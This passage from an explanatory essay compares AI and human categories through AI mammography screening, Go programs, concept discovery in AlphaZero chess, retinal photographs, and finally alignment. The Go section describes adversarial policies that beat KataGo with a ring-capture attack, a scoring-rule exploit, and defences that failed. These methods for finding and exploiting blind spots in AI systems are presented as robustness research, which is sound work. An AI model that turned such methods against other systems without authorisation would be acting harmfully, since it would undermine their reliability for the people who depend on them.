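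In MASAI, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, the other 1.2 might have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. Sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the cancer would have caused harm. If the extra 1.4 had all been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

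An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is some evidence of benefit, because invasive cancers are more dangerous than those confined to the milk ducts. But small tumours that have not spread would be expected whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early or harmless ones.

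Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers were harmless or were only found sooner. If AI support only found cancers sooner, the women in that group should have fewer cancers diagnosed in the following years, and the two groups' totals should converge, provided that both then get the same kind of screening. If the AI group still has more cancers in total after many years, some of the extra ones were probably harmless.

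## Go: moves that people adopted and positions that programs misjudge

Patient outcomes take years to appear, and treatment can distort them. The board game Go avoids both problems because a game lasts a few hours and the rules determine the winner. Go programs have been stronger than the best people for about ten years, and their evaluations of many positions differ from those of human experts. In some of these cases the experts turned out to be wrong, and in others the programs were.

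### The rules, and the categories that players added

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and the stones stay where they are placed unless captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, and connected stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. Under one common scoring method, each player's final score is the number of points they occupy or surround (their territory), and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

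These rules don't mention good moves or living groups. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first, and dead if its owner can't save it. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other is still empty. A good move improves a player's chance of winning. Nobody can calculate a whole game in advance, so players have relied on experience and tradition to recognise good moves.

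Categories of moves and groups in Go are useful only because they help players win. So if a program classifies a move or group differently from the experts, games can show which classification is right.

Modern Go programs use a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. David Wu's KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learns by playing against itself. It uses the winner of each game as the label, so the labels don't depend on human opinion. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, indicating the groups it treats as alive.

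### Move 37 and the corner invasion

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Conventional advice was against playing this way so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move.

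One win is very little evidence for one move out of a hundred or more. Suppose a move raises a player's chance of winning by a small amount $\delta$, from about 50%. To detect this, we could play $n$ games with the move and $n$ with the alternative. The difference between the two observed win rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. For the true difference to be twice as large as that, we would need

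$$n\approx\frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an improvement of one percentage point takes 20,000 games with each move. Only programs can play that many, so most of the evidence about individual moves comes from them.

The early 3-3 invasion is a better example than move 37 because professionals have played it many times since. Players often begin by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point and secure a small territory in the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to warn students against invading early because they considered the wall worth more than the corner. A later version of AlphaGo played the early invasion in online games against professionals around New Year 2017. It won all 60 games, and professionals soon adopted the invasion.

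Professionals still use what they learned from AlphaGo. In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a match against KataGo. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point in the second game, and Shin steered play into a sequence known as the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is an established series of opening moves). The sequence settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game, and Shin won.

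### Seventy years of professional moves

Adoption alone could be fashion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to measure whether professionals had actually improved. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose the move it would have played instead and estimated the chance of winning after both. The score of the human move was

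$$100-\big(\text{win rate after KataGo's move}-\text{win rate after the human move}\big)$$

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo gave its own move a 55% chance and the human move 52%, for example, the human move scored 97. The whole calculation required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

The quality of professional play, measured this way, changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The comparison controlled for which players were active each year, so turnover among players doesn't explain the rise.

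The researchers also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the collection. If that was the tenth move, the game's novelty was 60 − 10 = 50. This number tends to fall over time because the collection keeps growing. It jumped after strong programs arrived, which means that professionals were leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

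Shin and colleagues connected the two findings by comparing the quality of new and familiar moves before and after the change. The table shows their estimates converted to percentage-point differences in win rate from a familiar move played before AlphaGo.

| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| New move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60. New moves were still slightly worse on average than familiar ones, so originality by itself wasn't an advantage. Even a small improvement per move adds up, because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

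The study compares two periods and has no control group of professionals without access to the new programs. Something else could have changed in 2016 or 2017, although 66 nearly flat years followed by a sudden rise make coincidence unlikely. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

Their results also give a small reason not to treat adoption as proof of quality. The first ten moves of professional games seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then worsened again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings then, failed to appreciate them and given them up.

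### The problem of grading people with a program

The quality score has a weakness because a program assigns it and professionals now train with similar programs. Suppose KataGo gives a new opening move a 52% chance of winning and the traditional move 50%, but the two are equally good. Professionals who switch to the new move will gain two points on the quality score without playing any better. The rise after 2016 could therefore mean that people improved, that they came to share KataGo's biases, or both.

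Shin and colleagues did several checks, mainly to find out whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, so players couldn't have memorised the answer. Moves 21 to 50 also improved.
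- They looked at moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These improved as well.
- They added 600,000 program moves to the collection, dated just before the change, so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The checks are good evidence that players learned something more general than a list of moves. But they don't remove the circularity, because KataGo still measured every improvement in move quality. A player who had learned one of KataGo's misjudgments could apply it in unfamiliar positions and score higher there too. The novelty measure avoids this problem because no program judges the moves, but it doesn't measure whether the new moves are good.

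The circularity would be more serious if KataGo had learned from human opinions. It learned from games with a definite winner, so its estimates are more like predictions of biopsy results than predictions of radiologists' annotations. But they predict the results of games between copies of KataGo, so an opening it rates highly could still be poor for a person who can't handle the resulting fights as well.

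How good a move is depends partly on who has to answer it. In the first game of the 2026 match, KataGo began with an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. As Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin thought the move may have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless and he lost.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on a program's opinion

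Results among professionals can't show that they have all improved, because every game has one winner and one loser however well both play. Results against a fixed opponent would show it, and the nearest thing to that is a match against a program, where the rules alone decide the result.

The 2026 match provides some evidence of this kind. KataGo is so strong that Shin began with two extra stones on the board, an advantage worth about 18 points. After losing the first game, he won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), the AlphaGo of 2016 would need an estimated three extra stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms. If so, Lee, who lost 4–1 to AlphaGo without a handicap, would probably have needed more than three, whereas Shin won with two. The commentator Park Jung-sang similarly said in The Korea Times'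 *Humans strike back* (2026) that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from programs.

The argument is only weak evidence of real improvement. The estimate of three stones is rough, and The Korea Times mentions analysts who thought a human might need six against today's programs. Three games is also a very small sample. A player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had also spent months studying this opponent, and he may be more talented than Lee was.

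None of this isolates the effect of the 3-3 invasion. To measure it, we could have equally strong players finish many games from positions with and without the invasion, and count the wins. Such an early choice may change the win rate by only a percentage point or two, so the test would need so many games that the players would have to be programs, and the result would apply most directly to programs.

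Still, there is a reasonably good case that the invasion is a discovery. The program that played it won its games under the ordinary rules, and professionals with a strong incentive to refute it have studied it for nearly ten years and still play it. Players traditionally warned against it because of a judgement about the wall's value that nobody had been able to test on this scale.

### A ring of stones that a strong program thinks is safe

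In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find KataGo's mistakes. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During training and play, it could use KataGo's network to check what KataGo would do in a given position, but it couldn't see or change the network's internal values.

The first weakness they found concerned scoring. At the end of a game, people agree which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used count everything still on the board. The attacker left dead stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed instead of capturing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost on points. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was a real mistake, but a human referee would probably have given it the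 win. The researchers blocked this trick by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a weakness that exists under any scoring rules. It builds a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo needs to defend the ring, but it treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

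| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching longer is not a practical remedy.

The attacker beats KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Because the attacker is a poor Go player overall, its wins point to a particular mistake in KataGo rather than to greater general strength.

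Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then exploited the same weakness without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players repeated the attack against several programs. So the weakness is a general misjudgement that a person can describe, rather than a lucky series of moves.

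Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. It could not have won even this few games by ordinary skill. A member of the team, commenting on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), wrote that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world.

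### Two ways of counting liberties

In the same discussion, Wu proposed an explanation. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network may pass a running total from stone to stone. In a simplified version, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. In each layer, the stone adds this number to the total it received from the stone before it:

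$$T_i^{(k+1)}=\ell_i+T_{i-1}^{(k)}$$

Suppose 16 stones in a line have four liberties between them, each next to a different stone. If each layer passes the running total one stone along, the total at the last stone rises from zero to 4 after 16 layers and stays there, because no stone comes before the first one. If the same 16 stones form a ring, the four liberties are added again on every lap, so the total reaches 12 after three laps, or 48 layers. A group with four liberties may be in serious danger, while one with 12 usually has time to escape.

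To count each liberty once, the network would have to track where it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings of uncertain safety occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training does little to push the network toward the harder method. The two methods are like the two rules for the botanist's leaves. The easier one is a shortcut because it fails in positions that the rules of Go allow.

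Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the group inside it surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged the position. This is the kind of intervention Buckner recommends, and it shows that the closed ring matters. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that a few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two. Neither result shows that the network counts in laps. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right.

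If another program agreed with Shin and colleagues' grading of human moves, that would be only weak evidence that the grading is right, because programs that learned in similar ways can share weaknesses. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings as well. Agreement among image classifiers trained on the same photographs was weak evidence for the same reason. Rings are too rare, however, to have much effect on averages over millions of professional moves.

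### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on the kind of position it gets wrong. They started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved network, it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, again by attacking rings.

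Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each.

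| Defence | KataGo-style program's search | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring attack, with differences in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions about equally easily. The networks apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can die.

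The defences did make attacks harder. The program that had gone through nine rounds almost always beat the attackers it had already met. An attacker that had played no part in those rounds won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness in the December 2023 network that training on another kind of mistake had not removed. An attacker could get the network to give away two stones for no good reason and then exploit a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

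The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If passing totals between neighbours were the only cause, a network that didn't have to do so should have avoided the mistake. Yet even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one. The rarity of rings in training is still a plausible cause, since it applies to both designs. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to attack or protect a ring.

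Mixing the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that such a network significantly reduced the ring attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

### Searching for counterexamples

KataGo plays early 3-3 invasions, so it has a better category of "good opening" than people had before 2016, but it has a worse category of "living group" than an amateur has today. Its record against ordinary opponents can't show which of its categories is better than the human one and which is worse. If an endangered ring appeared in one game out of 1,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. By the earlier formula, detecting that difference would take about two million games with each version of the program. In Scientific American, Wu describes strong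 Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

An attacker can find the mistake because it creates the rare position instead of waiting for it to occur, and repeats whatever works. We can confirm its success without trusting its judgement, because the captured stones are off the board and the rules give it the win. People had trained with KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness.

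The same method can test a program's openings. Commenters on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* mention a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which strong programs misjudged until their developers added countermeasures. So a program's preference for an unfamiliar opening may not be a discovery. The 3-3 invasion has better support because both professionals and programs have had good reason to look for a refutation, and it remains in use. Their search has been long but not exhaustive, and they would have missed a refutation that requires stronger play than today's programs are capable of.

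A failed search for attacks is evidence only against the kinds of attack it could have found. The December 2023 network would have looked safe to anyone who tested it only with the attacker from 2022. In 2026, KataGo adopted a new transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes it in *Transformers are here* as much stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. No one appears to have published a test of this network against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The earlier transformer failed such a test, so neither the new design nor its greater strength is a good reason to assume that the ring weakness is gone.

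## Teaching a machine's category to people

Professional Go players learned the early 3-3 invasion by studying AlphaGo's games for themselves. Researchers have also tried to teach people a machine's category. They look inside a network for a pattern that people don't use, turn it into examples or a description, and test whether people can learn it. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) call this "learning from the learners" and argue that combining methods for explaining networks with reasoning about causes makes it possible.

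People can get better at a task by learning an artefact, so their improvement doesn't prove that the pattern they learned is real. Suppose someone shows a medical student how to tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from those of the NIH, perhaps by the metal token on the film. The student could then do well on Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia test without looking at the lungs.

Teaching is still useful as evidence, because people who can recognise a pattern without the machine can measure it in new cases and look for exceptions. How much their success shows depends on who or what decides the right answers.

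### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network nevertheless represents many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for concepts that people lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

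They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the line it preferred and some inferior ones, and recorded the activity of one layer of the network after each move. They then looked for a vector $v$, a list of weights for the units in that layer, that solves

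$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the layer's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of an inferior one. The product $v\cdot z$ measures how strongly a position shows the concept. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves few units. (A vector of zeros satisfies the condition trivially and doesn't count.)

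One of the layers has 16,384 units, and a single position supplies relatively few conditions, so many vectors will fit. This is the same problem as with the botanist's leaves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known ideas or apply to only one position, and used two filters to remove these.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil. They picked a version that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained the pupil to copy the finished program's choices in some of these positions and tested it on the others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

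The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the layer's activity for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which each set of recordings varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter detects ideas that are rarer in human games, but some grandmasters may still know them.

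### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. The players first solved about four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without being given a name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

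| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In a position illustrating one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting change was that Black's pawn had advanced one square, but this weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for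 this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is probably too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but much less decisive than the published figures.

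The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, although the researchers had used such a control with the network pupil. The final puzzles may have been easier, or players might have looked harder for surprising moves after seeing a dozen surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities but consider the second less likely, because players at this level routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. They could check by showing other grandmasters equally surprising positions based on different concepts, then giving them the same final puzzles.

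### When the machine marks the test

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The scores therefore measure how closely the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero, and they would be the same if AlphaZero were wrong.

Suppose researchers applied this method to KataGo and extracted the concept that leads it to treat a large ring of stones as safe. They could collect positions where a ring is in danger and KataGo plays elsewhere. An earlier version of KataGo or a professional player could learn to copy this. Both would score higher on new ring positions while getting worse at Go. The novelty filter wouldn't catch this error, because people seldom abandon a ring that is about to die.

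AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choices are probably better in most of these positions, but KataGo's mistake shows that a strong program can still misjudge a particular position. As a better test, strong programs of a different design could play many games from each puzzle, half after AlphaZero's move and half after the grandmaster's. The results, decided by the rules of chess, would show which move is better. The claim about Black's pawn suits this test well because, if it is true, moving one pawn will reverse the outcome.

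### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In medicine, researchers can teach people a machine's category and check their answers against something other than the machine's output. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell a patient's sex from these photographs, which eye doctors don't know how to do. The AUC was 0.97 both for 12,026 patients from a British study and for 999 from an American screening service.

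The test patients were new, but they came from the same two sources as the training patients. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues later came close to doing so. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network had an AUC of 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. The drop suggests that some of its cues were specific to the original data, but most of its accuracy carried over.

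Sex is a useful test case because the answer is in the patient's records and doesn't depend on how anyone reads the photograph. A camera setting could explain an AUC of 0.97 only if it separated men from women almost perfectly in both collections, which is hard to imagine. The network had almost certainly found a real difference between men's and women's eyes, but nobody could say what it was.

### Turning explanations into hypotheses

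Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to find the difference. They trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it couldn't use diseases that are more common in one sex. They then used heatmaps to see which parts of a photograph influenced its answer, and another program to alter photographs so that the network became more confident that they showed a man's or a woman's eye. The "male" versions acquired thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became sharper.

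The researchers used these pictures only to form 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then retested nine of them on another 400. Five held up after a correction for the number of tests. The table gives the size of each difference between men and women, in standard deviations.

| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
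|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel area, upper temporal quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel area, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Radius of the vessel-free centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
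| Vessel area, lower temporal quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |

Every difference shrank in the larger sample. This is normal when researchers use a small sample to choose which hypotheses to test further, because the ones that pass often do so partly by chance. Without the retest, the researchers would have announced four differences that they couldn't confirm.

The confirmed differences are also small. If a measurement follows bell curves of equal width that are $d$ standard deviations apart, picking the photograph with the higher value from a man's and a woman's will identify the man's with probability

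$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For the number of branches, the first sample implied 78%, and the second implied 58%. Guessing would give 50%.

These results are good evidence that the five differences exist among patients of the Vancouver hospital that supplied the fresh photographs. That hospital had also supplied some of the training images, so the differences still need testing elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence about what the network uses to predict sex, because the researchers measured the photographs and didn't check whether changing only the vessels would change the network's prediction. Their network was also much less accurate than Poplin and colleagues', with an AUC of 0.73 on Vancouver patients and 0.66 on a public collection, so it may have missed the best cues. In 2026, *Association between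 fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind sex prediction as elusive.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then taught the five features to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. The participants first saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. They then watched a short presentation on the features and practised on 50 pairs, with feedback after each answer. This took about 15 minutes in total. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

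| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Others | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and ended well above it. The correct answers came from the patients' records, so this is better evidence of a real pattern than the grandmasters' scores. Participants had learned to see something in the photographs that correlates with sex, whether or not the network used it.

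The experiment can't show that participants learned the five features rather than something else. Everyone received the same training, so no group got the feedback alone, and none got a presentation on features that had failed the retest. Fifty pairs with the right answers might be enough for people to pick up a difference that nobody had described. The final scores are higher than the 58% expected from counting branches, though people could also have combined several of the features.

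Delavari and colleagues observe that people did about as well as their network, and take this as consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. An AUC can be compared directly with a score on such pairs, but as with the image classifiers, equal scores don't show that people and the network used the same rule.

Eye doctors had no advantage over the others. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study by Biederman and Shiffrar of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long practice. Beginners did as well as professionals once someone pointed out a simple distinguishing feature. In such cases the hard part is finding the feature, so a machine could help most with that.

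### From sex to disease

Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) presents the method as a way to find new signs of disease. These would be harder to validate than signs of a patient's sex, which is on record. A diagnosis may be wrong, and sick patients differ from healthy ones in age, treatment and much else.

A later paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), examined whether eye damage from diabetes looks different in men and women. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity and severity of the disease, among other factors. This prevents a network from telling the sexes apart merely because, for example, the men were older. But men's and women's blood vessels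 differ even in healthy eyes, so a network could still use that difference to tell diabetic men from diabetic women. A feature counts as a sex-specific sign of the disease only if the difference between men and women is larger or smaller in diabetic eyes than in healthy ones.

### What heatmaps and examples leave out

Poplin and colleagues had also made heatmaps. Eye doctors who didn't know what each network was predicting looked at 100 photographs and noted which parts the maps highlighted. For sex, it was mainly the optic disc, but a heatmap shows only where a cue is, so people still had to guess which feature of the disc mattered. The size of the disc was one of the differences that Delavari and colleagues couldn't confirm, and its brightness and edge sharpness had failed even in the first sample.

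The heatmaps also came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that produced the AUC of 0.97, so the more accurate networks might have used other cues. For body mass index and diastolic blood pressure, the maps were either uniform or highlighted the circular edge of the photograph. Poplin and colleagues suggested that those signals might be spread over the whole image.

This makes heatmaps a poor way to catch a shortcut that nobody suspects. For example, if a network relies on a difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-rays, its heatmap can still highlight the lungs, just as an inspector would expect from a network that had learned to recognize the disease.

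Another kind of explanation presents other images that activate the network similarly, much as Schut and colleagues presented positions that share a concept. People then have to work out what the examples have in common and whether it ought to matter. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether they do. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated program's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous and five similar images offered as an explanation. The five images either matched the original in a given feature or varied in it. Participants rated the program from 0 to 100.

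| Feature | Rating if it matched | Rating if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background scenery | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background had nothing to do with the danger, so a program whose examples always had the same background was probably relying on an irrelevant cue, like a cow detector that responds to grass. Participants should have rated it lower, and an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the program would fail on other images. But on average they made no significant distinction. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones.

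People made the reverse mistake in an earlier experiment with 33 participants (Müller, 2025, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*). They rated a program that sensibly ignored a less relevant detail about as low as one that consistently got the detail wrong.

In both experiments, participants rated an imaginary program, and most had no special knowledge of railways. Müller and Klausing also cite studies in which explanations helped people notice irrelevant cues, usually cues that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An unfamiliar category is probably more like the railway scenes, where several features change at once. People who study examples of it may learn the machine's shortcut along with its discovery and consider both reasonable.

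### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like ideas people already have. For example, they describe the concept behind the bishop move as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, which could describe a lot of good chess. They concede that it isn't obvious what their two example positions have in common. They avoided having to put concepts into words by letting the grandmasters learn from puzzles.

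A new word would make the concept easier to discuss and would allow a test that the puzzles don't. Two grandmasters who had learned the word separately could each sort new positions by whether they show the concept. If the grandmasters agreed with each other and with the network, they would have learned the same category.

People who learned a machine's category still wouldn't know whether it is a good one. Anyone can learn to apply the new word "grue" correctly from Goodman's definition, but it still leads to false predictions about emeralds. Sharing a word for a machine's concept makes its predictions easier to check, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

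### Patterns that people can't learn

The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 concepts. This is weak evidence against those concepts, since each player saw only four examples per concept and had limited time to study them. The method could also have missed good concepts, because it considered only those that a weighted sum of a layer's activity can represent.

People may also fail to learn a pattern because of how they see, as in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar objects. Nobody would notice the faint brightness pattern in the earlier frog and truck example, but a person could still use it with a light meter.

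Even in the eye study, the researchers counted the branches with ordinary software rather than by eye, after a separate network had traced the blood vessels. Researchers can run the same tests on new photographs for a pattern that no one can learn to see, if they can define it well enough to measure it.

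## Whether AI and human concepts converge, and why it matters for alignment

People can use a pattern they can't see if an instrument can measure it. But many instructions to AI systems, such as "avoid harm" or "be honest", use concepts that no instrument measures. This is part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of building systems that do what people intend. A system told to avoid harm will act on its own learned category of harm, which may differ from the human one.

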